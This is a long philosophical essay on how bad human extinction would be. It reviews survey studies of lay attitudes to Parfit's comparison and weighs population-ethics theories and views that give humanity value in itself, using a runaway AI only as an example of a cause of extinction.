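Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, but nobody tested this for thirty-five years. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put his comparison to members of the British and American public and to students at Oxford. The abstract gives 2,507 participants, although the group sizes in the text add up to 2,485.

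The researchers began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said that it would. Asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, the participants gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to judge extinction worse. When asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, they gave an average answer of 4.45, close to the neutral midpoint of 4, whereas someone who held the total view would have answered 7.

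For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

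Only 23% of the British participants who answered this question and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad, so Parfit was right to guess that most people would disagree with him. Among the Oxford students, 37% shared his view, which was still a minority.

Other participants, chosen at random, saw a changed version of the question:

- In the animal version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less strongly for individual zebras and so to think more about the species. They chose zebras because their extinction would hardly affect humans.
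- In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe killed nobody, but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- In the reminder version, the outcomes were the same as in the original, but a short text asked people to remember the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, and would have no future if everyone died.
- In the utopia version, humanity went on for a very long time, without war, crime or depression, in a future "better than today in every conceivable way". After the catastrophe that killed 80%, this happened once the population had recovered. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost for ever.

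| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad. All the changes from the original are statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), so the effect of removing the killing is less certain than the others.

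The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, which was about one in six of the British participants who saw the original version and one in three of the Oxford students. Somebody who thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on in a ruined world would have been excluded. If we count all 99 students who saw the original question, the share who found extinction uniquely bad falls from 37% to 24%.

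The researchers also gave the original and utopia versions to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. They recruited these people through social media groups and a newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the original version and 95% in the utopia version. This suggests that answers to the question reflect a difference that matters in real life, because Parfit's answer is far more common among those who work on the problem. We can't tell from this whether the answer led them to the work or they picked it up there, and many of them had probably read Parfit.

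### Do people overlook the future or value it less?

Most people disagree with Parfit, perhaps because they do not think about the future when they picture billions of deaths, or perhaps because they do think about it but care less than he did about people who do not exist yet. If the first explanation is right, most of them might come to agree with him after thinking it over, but if the second is right, they have a real moral disagreement with him.

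The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that people overlook the future. The reminder contained nothing new to a thoughtful person, yet it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both Britain and the United States. Someone who had already considered the future and given it little importance would have had no reason to answer differently. In both countries, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought favours Parfit's answer, though they say more research is needed. The correlation could have other causes.

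But even after reading that extinction would mean no future for humanity, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead was greater than the difference between 80% and everyone dead. It is hard to say that they had overlooked the loss of the future. The lukewarm answers about whether a new happy person makes the world better also suggest that many people do not think of future lives as the total view requires.

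Even so, they may care about the future but expect too little from it. The utopia version raised the share well above what the reminder achieved, and the researchers infer that people care about how good the future will be. That seems likely, but the utopia version also mentioned the loss of all knowledge and culture, and it promised that the survivors would recover, while the reminder said only that they might. Someone who doubts that civilisation could recover from losing 80% of its people has good reason to think that most of the damage is done by then, whatever they think about future generations. The experiment cannot separate doubts about recovery from low hopes for the future, or either from a belief that unborn people do not count.

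The study has two further limits. Each participant saw only one version, so we know that the reminder changed the proportion of people giving each answer, but not what kind of person it persuaded or whether the change would have lasted. Participants also chose which difference was greater but did not say by how much, so someone who thought the step to extinction was slightly worse counts the same as someone who agreed with Parfit that it was very much worse, or with Sagan that it was a million times worse.

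Schubert concludes in his blog post of the same title that people's views on this question may be rather unstable, partly because it is difficult and partly because most of them have not thought much about it before. On this evidence, overlooking the future explains a good part of the disagreement with Parfit, but probably not all of it. The evidence does not settle whether Parfit was right, since he already believed that most people were mistaken.

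In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans died out within the next hundred years. They did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said extinction would be bad, as did 70% of the Chinese sample. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. These figures are lower than the 78% in the earlier study, but that study offered only "bad" and "not bad", so the difference need not mean that people have become less concerned about extinction.

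Coleman and colleagues also gave the first American sample a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern what would be missing after everyone had died. People evidently do recognise such losses when they see them listed, which fits the idea that they tend to overlook them otherwise. People in the surveys also thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. This is weaker evidence that they care about such losses, because even a painless death deprives its victim of the years to come.

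How urgently people want to prevent extinction may not show how bad they think it would be. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. In an earlier survey, the median American put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, it would have to be 40%.

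The threshold is strange even for someone who cares only about the living, so it may not show that people care little about future generations. A 30% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, far more than car crashes or poor healthcare could cause in a generation. The threshold is also easy to shift. In an experiment with a thousand Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. Yet the two halves gave extinction almost the same priority when they weighed it against healthcare, education and other present concerns. People do not seem to rank these goals by counting the lives at stake, whether of people alive now or of people yet to be born.

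## Is it a loss if people are never born?

On the total view, most of what a runaway AI would destroy is the well-being of people who do not exist yet. But if the AI kills everyone, those people will never exist, and nobody will be left to miss the lives they might have had. The philosopher Toby Ord now thinks that protecting humanity's future could well be our most important duty. When he was younger, though, he "sometimes took comfort" in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, because people who never come into existence cannot suffer, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books.

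The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Someone with this view can condemn the killing of eight billion people, but will question whether anyone is worse off because no people exist in the year 3000.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige us to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be more happy than miserable. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the critics had misread the theory. On his reading, it requires that anyone who exists be as happy as possible, but it does not imply anything about how many people there should be.

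Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly. The king plans to annex a city on Mars whose inhabitants are extremely happy. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier than before. Narveson thinks the birth of a happy child increases the general happiness only in this spurious way. The neighbours are as happy as they were. The child is happy, but no happier than before he was born, because there is no earlier state to compare. If the boy would grow up to bring peace to the world, that could be a good reason to have him, but the reason would be other people's happiness.

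The example is less convincing than it looks. The Martians were already happy before the annexation, so the king adds no happiness to the universe, whereas the parents do. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought this difference mattered. He compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings, and could not help preferring the larger. Narveson considered this preference a matter of taste. He argued that we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many as we can, and that we likewise have duties to people who exist but no duty to create people to have duties to. On his last page he applied this to humanity as a whole, denying that a universe with people in it is morally better, as such, than one without them.

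Narveson did think that we have a duty not to create miserable children. He argued that we can break a duty to relieve suffering only if someone suffers whom we could have spared. A couple who have a child knowing that he will inherit a disease that keeps him in pain all his life have failed that child, whereas a couple who stay childless have no child to fail. Philosophers call the resulting position the procreation asymmetry. It holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one does not make it better. This fits most people's reactions well. Few would blame a couple for not having a child who would have been happy, but many would blame them for knowingly conceiving one who would know only pain. Narveson later summarised his view of happy lives in a slogan that Greaves quotes in *Population axiology*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about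 making happy people".

The two halves are hard to reconcile. If a happy child is no better off for having been born, a miserable child should be no worse off for it either, and Narveson accepts this. His account of duties avoids the problem, because breaking a duty can have a victim without any comparison to non-existence. But someone who ranks outcomes and says that the miserable child makes the world *worse* accepts that an outcome can be worse even though nobody would otherwise have been better off. They then need a reason not to treat happiness the same way. Beard and Kaczmarek draw on a late paper by Parfit, who argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not *better for* them than never existing. If he is right, something good may be missing when a person is never born, even though nobody is worse off.

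### When different people would exist

Person-affecting views also face a problem when humanity survives. Suppose a government can conserve a country's natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for people now and much worse in two hundred years. It also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations none of the people alive would have existed under conservation. Their lives are poor but still worth living, so the policy is worse for none of them. Parfit, who made this non-identity problem famous, concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person.

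Greaves considers an extreme case in which two possible future populations are the same size but have no members in common, and everyone in one lives in bliss while everyone in the other lives in hell. If only people alive now matter, the two futures are equally good, which she calls obviously absurd. One could say instead that only people who actually live, now or later, matter. But then, strangely, whether survival is better than extinction depends on which one happens. If humanity survives, later generations are actual and their happiness makes survival better, but if humanity dies out, they never live and their absence is no loss.

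A more radical response is that we can rank two outcomes only if exactly the same people exist in both. We then couldn't compare outcomes A and C, even though C includes the killing of eight billion people. Greaves says that such theories also discard comparisons we should keep.

The procreation asymmetry is more modest because it concerns only the addition of people. Someone who accepts it can still say that the blissful population is better than the one in hell, or that conservation is better than depletion.

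### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

The philosopher Nils Holtug thinks the asymmetry implies that it can be better to let humanity die out even if nearly everyone born in the future would be happy, a conclusion its defenders can hardly want. Suppose the last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate it, billions of people will live, and nearly all of them will be happy, but a few, say one in every 100,000, will be miserable. Under the asymmetry, the misery of those few counts against creating them, while the happiness of the others doesn't count in favor of creating them, so it would be better to have no children.

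One in 100,000 people is 80,000 people in a population of eight billion. Among the 800 trillion in the larger version of Sagan's estimate, it is eight billion, as many as a runaway AI would kill today. If Holtug's reasoning is correct, someone who accepts the asymmetry may have to regard even a violent extinction as the lesser evil.

Holtug presents this as an objection to the asymmetry. Knutsson (2015) replies that the example mixes in irrelevant considerations. Someone who recoils from Holtug's conclusion may be thinking about the loss of the species, its languages, art and knowledge, all of which could be valuable even if extra happy people are not. Knutsson prefers an example by Christopher Meacham, in which a deity can create one of two worlds. Both are full of well-off people whose descendants will go on indefinitely, but one contains two more people, one as happy as you like and the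 other with a life only just not worth living. Meacham no longer finds it counterintuitive that the deity should leave these two out. In Knutsson's own variant, a hundred people either stop having children now or carry on for ten more happy generations, which will produce no great art or substantial new knowledge. If the ten generations still seem an improvement, their happiness is a more likely explanation, though he admits that people may also be responding to the longer survival of the species.

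This defence makes Holtug's conclusion easier to accept, but Mogensen argues that the conclusion does not follow. Holtug assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing together always make a bad thing, which the philosopher Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. Adding a happy life cannot be neutral in the sense of adding zero, so the principle cannot be defended by pointing out that minus one plus zero is minus one.

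Suppose Afryea has a lifetime well-being of 5 in each of three worlds. In the first she lives alone, in the second Beom-seok also exists with a well-being of 5, and in the third he exists with a well-being of 6. If adding him didn't change the value of the world at all, the second and third worlds would each be exactly as good as the first, and so exactly as good as each other. But the third is better than the second, because he is better off and nobody is worse off. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore do better to say that the world with an extra happy person and the smaller world are *unranked*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

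Mogensen then adds a third person, Csaba. In the table, a negative number stands for a life not worth living, and a dash means the person never exists.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | – | – |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 | –1 | 5 |

The argument goes as follows:

1. P is not better than Q. This assumes neutrality, since Q only adds two people whose lives are worth living.
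2. R is better than Q. The same people exist in both, and this assumes that Csaba's gain of 4 outweighs Beom-seok's loss of 2.
3. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q. This assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that whatever is better than R is also better than anything R is better than.
4. Since P is not better than Q, it is not better than R either.

Yet R differs from P only by one life worth living and one not worth living. By the decomposition principle, R should be worse than P, so anyone who accepts the other assumptions must reject the principle. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

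We can apply this reasoning to Holtug's numbers. Suppose the last people on Earth could have 100,000 descendants, all living at level 1, barely above the point at which life is worth living. Neutrality implies that having no descendants would not be better. Now suppose instead that 99,999 of them would live at level 50 and one at –50. Most people would probably consider this better than everyone living at level 1. If it is, having no descendants is not better than this future either, despite its one miserable life.

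Critics of Holtug's argument will probably attack step 2. They could say that no gain to a happy person justifies pushing somebody else below zero, but this is a strong claim about suffering that the asymmetry does not include. Frick has tried a different response, on which the ranking of two outcomes can change when a third becomes available. Mogensen finds this hard to apply to outcomes that arise naturally, with nobody choosing between them.

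The argument fails if there is too much misery, because it requires a comparison population that is worse than the mixed one but in which every life is worth living. If most of the 100,000 were at –50, there would be no such population, and the asymmetry would count against creating them.

### Greedy neutrality also swallows good things

This reasoning helps someone who accepts the asymmetry and wants humanity to survive, because it implies that a few miserable lives do not make extinction better. But it also makes it hard to show that *survival* is better. Mogensen compares three more worlds.

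| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | – |
| T | 6 | 1 |
| U | 5 | 5 |

By neutrality, U is not better than S, because it only adds Beom-seok. U is better than T, because the same two people exist, their total well-being is 10 instead of 7, and they share it equally. This assumes that if the same people exist in two outcomes, the one with more total well-being and perfect equality is better, other things being equal. Even people who do not care about equality can accept this, as long as they do not think inequality is good. If T were better than S, then U would also be better than S, because U is better than T. But U is not better than S, so T is not better than S.

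This is peculiar, since Afryea is better off in T and the only other difference is an extra person who is glad to be alive. Mogensen applies this to people who accept the asymmetry but value human survival for some other reason, such as the belief that humanity is worth preserving. On their view, the arrival of future generations might cancel out that value, even if every one of their lives is well worth living.

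The problem is broader than that, because the good that disappears in the example is a benefit to a living person. S could be a world in which a runaway AI cuts Afryea's life short, and T a world in which she lives on and Beom-seok comes into existence later. The extra year or decade is plainly good for her, yet T is not better overall. Beom-seok's life in T doesn't have to be poor for this to happen. Someone who thinks that larger gains can outweigh smaller losses could get the same result by comparing (5, –), (6, 6) and (5, 9).

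The asymmetry counts future misery but not future happiness, which makes even the comparison between killing people and letting them live unclear. Someone who leaves future people out of the comparison altogether avoids this difficulty, because the deaths of the eight billion people now alive settle the matter. But they must then say that a blissful future and a hellish one are equally good if nobody now alive will see either.

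Broome thinks such results are a reason to give up the intuition of neutrality. Harvard University's summary of his lecture *Weighing Lives* reports his worry that greedy neutrality could cancel out all our judgements about environmental and social policies that affect the size of the population. Mogensen and others would rather drop the decomposition principle, and *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) argues that neutrality can survive Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. Philosophers also still disagree about whether the asymmetry is compatible with thinking that extinction is bad. Roberts's draft for an Oxford conference, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025), examines Jeff McMahan's explanation of why extinction would be the worst outcome. She considers three of his points unassailable but thinks the explanation also needs a fourth, closely associated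 with the asymmetry, which he has yet to establish.

### Theories that give every added life a value

One can avoid these puzzles by denying that added lives are neutral. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) examined whether several theories of this kind could still accommodate the intuition of neutrality. The theories below can do so only at a single level of well-being. On the total view, that level is zero, and adding any life above it makes the world better.

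The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which he could not accept. Eight billion people at level 100 have a total well-being of 800 billion, and a trillion people at level 1 have a total of a trillion, so on this view the second population is better, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit imagined such people as never suffering but having only "muzak and potatoes". *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that nearly everyone accepts *some* exchange of quality for quantity, since our world of eight billion seems better than a world with one slightly happier person. Some philosophers accept the conclusion for such reasons, and others avoid it by holding that no amount of muzak and potatoes can be as valuable as goods such as friendship or science. A person who rejects the conclusion can still think that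 a billion excellent lives are better than none, so rejecting it does not directly support indifference to extinction. But the theories designed to avoid it set a higher standard for the future than the total view does.

**Critical-level theories** subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up. Suppose the critical level is 20. If humanity survives and a hundred more people live at level 30, they add 100 × (30 – 20) = 1,000 to the value of the world. If they live at level 15, they subtract 500, and extinction would have been better, although each of them is glad to be alive. On these theories, survival is therefore better than extinction only if future lives are on average above the critical level. The theories also imply that adding a single person in agony at level –50, which subtracts 70, is better than adding the hundred people at level 15.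 Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the critical level makes it less likely, but then a huge population just above that level starts to resemble the one in the Repugnant Conclusion.

The condition could matter a great deal in a digital future. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy run by software copies of human brains, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. Mogensen notes that such short lives would probably fall below a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the enormous numbers of digital minds in Bostrom's estimates lived like this, they would then count against survival.

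**Average theories** compare the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a hundred people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 40. If a hundred more follow at 50, the average rises to 45 and survival is better. If they live at 30 instead, the average falls to 35 and extinction would have been better. Even if future people have good lives, survival is better only if they are better off on average than past and present people. It seems odd that the value of our descendants' lives should depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

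The theory gives even odder results if the average includes animals, as it should if they have moral status. Most sentient beings that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and Mogensen sees some reason to fear that their lives contained more bad than good on average, though he thinks this is hard to decide. Suppose average welfare so far is –10. A future in which everyone has a welfare of –5 would raise the average, so the theory would rank survival above extinction even though nobody in that future had a life worth living. Most specialists find this extremely implausible. However, when Mogensen and several colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare specific populations, many judged that adding people in terrible suffering was good if it raised the average. When asked about this in general terms, people tended to disapprove, but only mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from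 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

**Variable-value theories** combine the total and average views. Their appeal, Greaves explains, is that one more happy person seems to matter more if only ten people will ever live than if a hundred billion will. These theories multiply average wellbeing by a number that grows with population size, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. For example, the multiplier for *N* people could be *N* ÷ (*N* + 100).

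| People so far (average 40) | Value if they are the last | Value if as many again live at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 × 0.50 = 20.0 | 35 × 0.67 = 23.3 |
| 10,000 | 40 × 0.990 = 39.6 | 35 × 0.995 = 34.8 |

A future at level 30 makes the world better if few people have lived before it, and worse if many have. The number of past lives at which it starts to make the world worse depends on the multiplier, but around a hundred billion humans have already lived, and vastly more animals. If that is enough to bring the multiplier near its ceiling, variable-value theories require almost the same of the future as average theories do.

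### How the theories rank survival

Nobody has found a theory that avoids all these problems, and there may not be one. Greaves describes a series of proofs that no theory can satisfy various sets of attractive conditions, such as avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. She thinks choosing a theory means deciding which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. The theories can still agree about a particular case, and the table shows which assumptions are needed under each theory for survival to be better than extinction.

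| Theory | Survival is better if | Survival is worse if | The two are unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | lives from now on hold more good than bad in sum | they hold more bad than good | never |
| Critical-level theories | future lives are on average above the critical level | they are on average below it | never |
| Average theories | future lives raise the average of all lives | they lower it | never |
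| Variable-value theories, after a large past population | future lives are better than the past average | they are clearly below it | never |
| Asymmetry with the decomposition principle | the harm to the living outweighs all future misery | future misery outweighs that harm | if the two cannot be weighed against each other |
| Asymmetry with greedy neutrality | hard to establish once new people are born | too many future lives are miserable | in most other cases |
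| Outcomes with different people cannot be compared | never | never | always |

The table's conditions for the first four theories cover only future lives, not the deaths of people now alive. Those deaths make extinction worse on all four theories, and they could determine the ranking if only a few more generations were going to follow. But if humanity would otherwise have lasted for millions of years, the ranking would depend almost entirely on how good the later lives would have been.

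## Is humanity worth keeping for its own sake?

Population theories judge the future by the well-being of the people in it. Yet many people who would be horrified by human extinction don't want humanity to be as large as possible. A couple can want the species to last and feel no guilt about having one child or none. The philosopher Owen Clifton notes another mismatch in an abstract on the Queen's University website. A dystopia can contain more total happiness than a utopia, presumably if it has enough people, but only the loss of the utopia seems terrible.

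### Preserving what has value

In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Frick (2017) tries to explain why someone might want humanity to survive without wanting there to be more people. He begins with final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Great works of art, cultures and natural wonders are common examples. Frick argues that humanity has final value too, because of its unique capacities. Humans use complex language, think rationally, respond to moral reasons, make and enjoy art, pursue science and have a sense of their own history.

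He then asks how we should respond to something with final value. A total utilitarian thinks that more of a good thing is better, but we can also cherish, protect and savour something without wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to stay standing but need not want a second one. If humanity is valuable in this way, the fitting response is to be disposed to preserve it. That gives us a reason to make humanity last longer, but no reason to increase the number of people living in any one century.

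Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. He thinks that if our descendants' lives were not worth living, that would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason to keep humanity going.

Finneron-Burns uses the example of the Sphinx to show what she thinks is a gap in Frick's argument. Humans die, while a sphinx lasts, so if valuing humans doesn't commit us to creating more of them, we could value them properly and still let the species die out. Frick has told her he does not intend this. She suggests comparing humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. This seems to repair the argument, since a forest needs enough trees to survive, not as many as possible. But Frick then has to mean humanity rather than individual humans, and to say what humanity is. He hints at an answer by imagining generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those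 before. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost.

Handfield asks whether it matters how long humanity lasts if the lives are the same. He compares a population the size of New York's that soon dies out with one the size of Swindon's, a mid-sized English town, that lasts far longer. Every life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Frick's account seems to favour the Swindon-sized population, but Handfield thinks neither is better. He agrees with Lenman that a species cannot die young as a person can, because humanity has no normal lifespan. Whether today is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on when we die out. Frick could reply that the Sphinx has no normal lifespan either, but its destruction tomorrow would still be a loss.

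The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude, which he called conservatism. It is a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. A curator who could swap a good painting for a better one by burning the first has some reason to refuse, because the painting matters for its own sake and not only for the amount of beauty it contains. Machines that composed better music and did better science than we do would therefore not automatically make up for our disappearance.

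Cohen believed that his conservatism conflicted with the idea that we should always bring about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that we can count the survival of valuable things among the features that make an outcome better. If he is right, a conservative can say that a world in which humanity survives is *better* than one in which an AI destroys it, and not merely that we ought to prevent the destruction.

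Scheffler starts from what people already care about. He thinks valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so it would be odd to claim to value a language or tradition and not mind at all if it disappeared. Most of what we value in this way needs people to carry it on. In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he also argues for reasons that do not depend on anyone's attachments, including a reason to extend the chain of generations in conditions where people can flourish.

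Handfield uses a thought experiment to test how much weight this kind of value could have. He imagines a meteorite that kills everyone. In one version it also vaporises all human artefacts. In the other, the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery survive for some years with nobody to see them, but one person first gets a hard kick in the shins. He finds it extremely difficult to believe that saving the paintings would be worth the kick. This is a stronger objection to valuing objects that nobody is left to see than to Frick's view, because Frick wants to preserve the people who can paint and look at paintings.

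### The only beings who can act morally

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had given people the power to end their own history, and that older moral theories offered little guidance on it. As far as we know, only humans can take responsibility for anything. Jonas argued that this capacity creates a duty to ensure that beings who have it continue to exist. He thought we owe this duty to what he called the idea of Man, rather than to particular future people, who have no right to be born. His argument therefore does not depend on showing that anyone loses out by never existing.

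Jonas modeled responsibility on the duty that any adult who can help has toward a helpless newborn. But people who are never born have no needs, unlike the newborn. It is also hard to see why beings with responsibilities must ensure that there will always be such beings. Narveson's point that we need not make promises just to keep them applies here too. Jonas answered that living nature has purposes, that it is better for there to be purposes than none, and that the world should not lose the only being that can take responsibility for them. Someone who sees no purposes in nature would need a different argument.

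In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord offers an argument for preserving humanity that relies on less metaphysics. Humans are the only beings we know of who can examine the world and decide to do what is best. If we die out, Ord writes, that "upward force" will vanish. And if no other moral agents exist or will ever arise, nobody anywhere will again do something because it is right. He concludes that our survival may matter on a cosmic scale.

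We don't know whether we are alone, and even if we are, being rare makes a thing important only if it is good. Beings who can do right can also do wrong, and without humans there would have been no slavery. Ord can answer that only moral agents can recognise a wrong and put it right. Animals suffered from disease and parasites for hundreds of millions of years before anyone thought of helping them. This is a good answer, but it makes humanity valuable largely for what it will do, so the argument is only as strong as our hopes for how people will behave. The argument also doesn't require the agents to be human, and Ord says his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

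### Unfinished business

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that human history had been an exciting story and that it would be a shame if it stopped soon, with some long-term endeavours unfinished. He could not argue for humanity's survival from the happiness of future people, because he denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. He regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference and did not claim that others had to share it.

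In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to justify the preference for keeping humanity by arguing that humans build on what earlier generations learned and seem to have only just begun. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but it took up farming only about 12,000 years ago and discovered quantum mechanics about a century ago. Chimpanzees, by contrast, live much as they did millions of years ago, and nobody expects them to be very different in two hundred years. Knutzen thinks Scheffler leaves out this capacity for further development, because someone who only wants to preserve what people now value might be content with a culture that never changed again.

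Only some worthwhile goals give us a reason for humanity to continue. Knutzen points out that feeding the hungry is more urgent than exploring space, but that future people's need for food can't justify keeping humanity going, while their chance to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might. His main example is science, which no individual or generation could complete. He thinks that further progress would make human history collectively meaningful, beyond the meaning in individual lives.

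Knutzen accepts that this reason against extinction would not apply if humanity had completed all its valuable tasks or had never taken any on, and he concedes that many people will find this very implausible. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny, 2025) argues that Knutzen need not have conceded so much. On Susan Wolf's account, a person's life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects that the person cares about. Some such projects can be finished, such as building the Sagrada Família, but many have no end point, such as making art or keeping slavery abolished, which each generation has to work at. Someone with no projects also has a reason to look for some, and so would a humanity that had never begun any.

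With these changes, the argument applies to many more futures but becomes much more like the total view. Masny compares a history in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which the same number complete it over five thousand years, with fewer at work at any one time. He thinks the two histories are equally meaningful, other things being equal. Extinction is then bad because humanity misses an opportunity for meaning, much as on the total view it misses one for happiness. One difference may remain, because Wolf thinks we should want enough meaning in our lives but perhaps not as much as possible.

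Neither version quite explains why it is bad to leave a project unfinished when nobody remains who wanted to finish it. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing our own extinction would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. On this view even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong somebody, whereas Finneron-Burns concluded from contractualism that it would not. But posterity has already benefited a good deal from those sacrifices. A woman who worked herself to death in 1850 so that her grandchildren could go to school got what she wanted. The argument is stronger for people who worked towards something no generation has yet enjoyed, such as a just world.

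### Does a longer history mean greater achievement?

Perfectionists hold that excellence in art, science, politics or sport is good in itself, even if it makes nobody happier. In the *Iliad*, Achilles must choose between a short, glorious life and a long, contented one at home, and Mogensen thinks we understand his choice best if we treat glory and well-being as separate goods. In Thomas Hurka's version of perfectionism, the good is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. Parfit's argument from ideal goods was also perfectionist.

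Hurka denies that perfectionists should always favour a longer history, even though nobody's achievements can be less than nothing, since there seems to be no such thing as developing one's reason to a negative degree. He compares a history to a career. Many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his late fights against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. Fighting as well as Ali did on those nights would have been the high point of most other boxers' careers, but for him it was a sad decline. Hurka concludes that it is better to average achievement than to add it up.

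Suppose three ages of history score 60, 80 and 50 for their achievements. If we add the scores, the third age raises the total from 140 to 190. If we average them, it lowers the result from 70 to about 63. If only the highest achievement counts, as Mogensen thinks Parfit assumed, the third age makes no difference. More time gives humanity more chances to surpass its best, but Handfield thinks physical limits must eventually prevent it from doing so. Hurka suggests that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and that repetitions are worth less and less. Later ages would then be bound to fall short of earlier ones, unless there is an enormous number of things to achieve. Mogensen takes perfectionism to advise that humanity end some day rather than gradually decline.

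The comparison with Ali is doubtful, though, because his last fights are part of the same career as his earlier ones, while a minor composer born in 2500 wouldn't change Bach's record. For the comparison to hold, we would have to treat humanity as a single person with a single career. Even then, the average would include everyone who has ever lived, most of whom had little chance to do science or write books, so future generations could raise it even if they fell well short of Bach.

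A more serious problem for Hurka's theory is that human nature may change. In *The Time Machine*, H. G. Wells describes the Eloi, our small, dim-witted descendants in the year 802,701. If the Eloi make full use of the few capacities natural to them, Hurka's theory seems to imply that nothing regrettable has happened. Mogensen finds this hard to believe or to reconcile with the spirit of perfectionism.

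### How much could humanity's own value outweigh?

Anyone who thinks humanity is valuable apart from the well-being of its members has to say how the two compare when they conflict. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that nobody can do this in a principled way. He supposes that humanity could either die out in about 2200, naturally so that killing isn't involved, or go on indefinitely. Extinction seems better if everyone in the future would be miserable, and he expects Frick and Scheffler to agree, but survival seems better if everyone's life would be just worth living. He then imagines changing the lives one at a time from just worth living to just not worth living.

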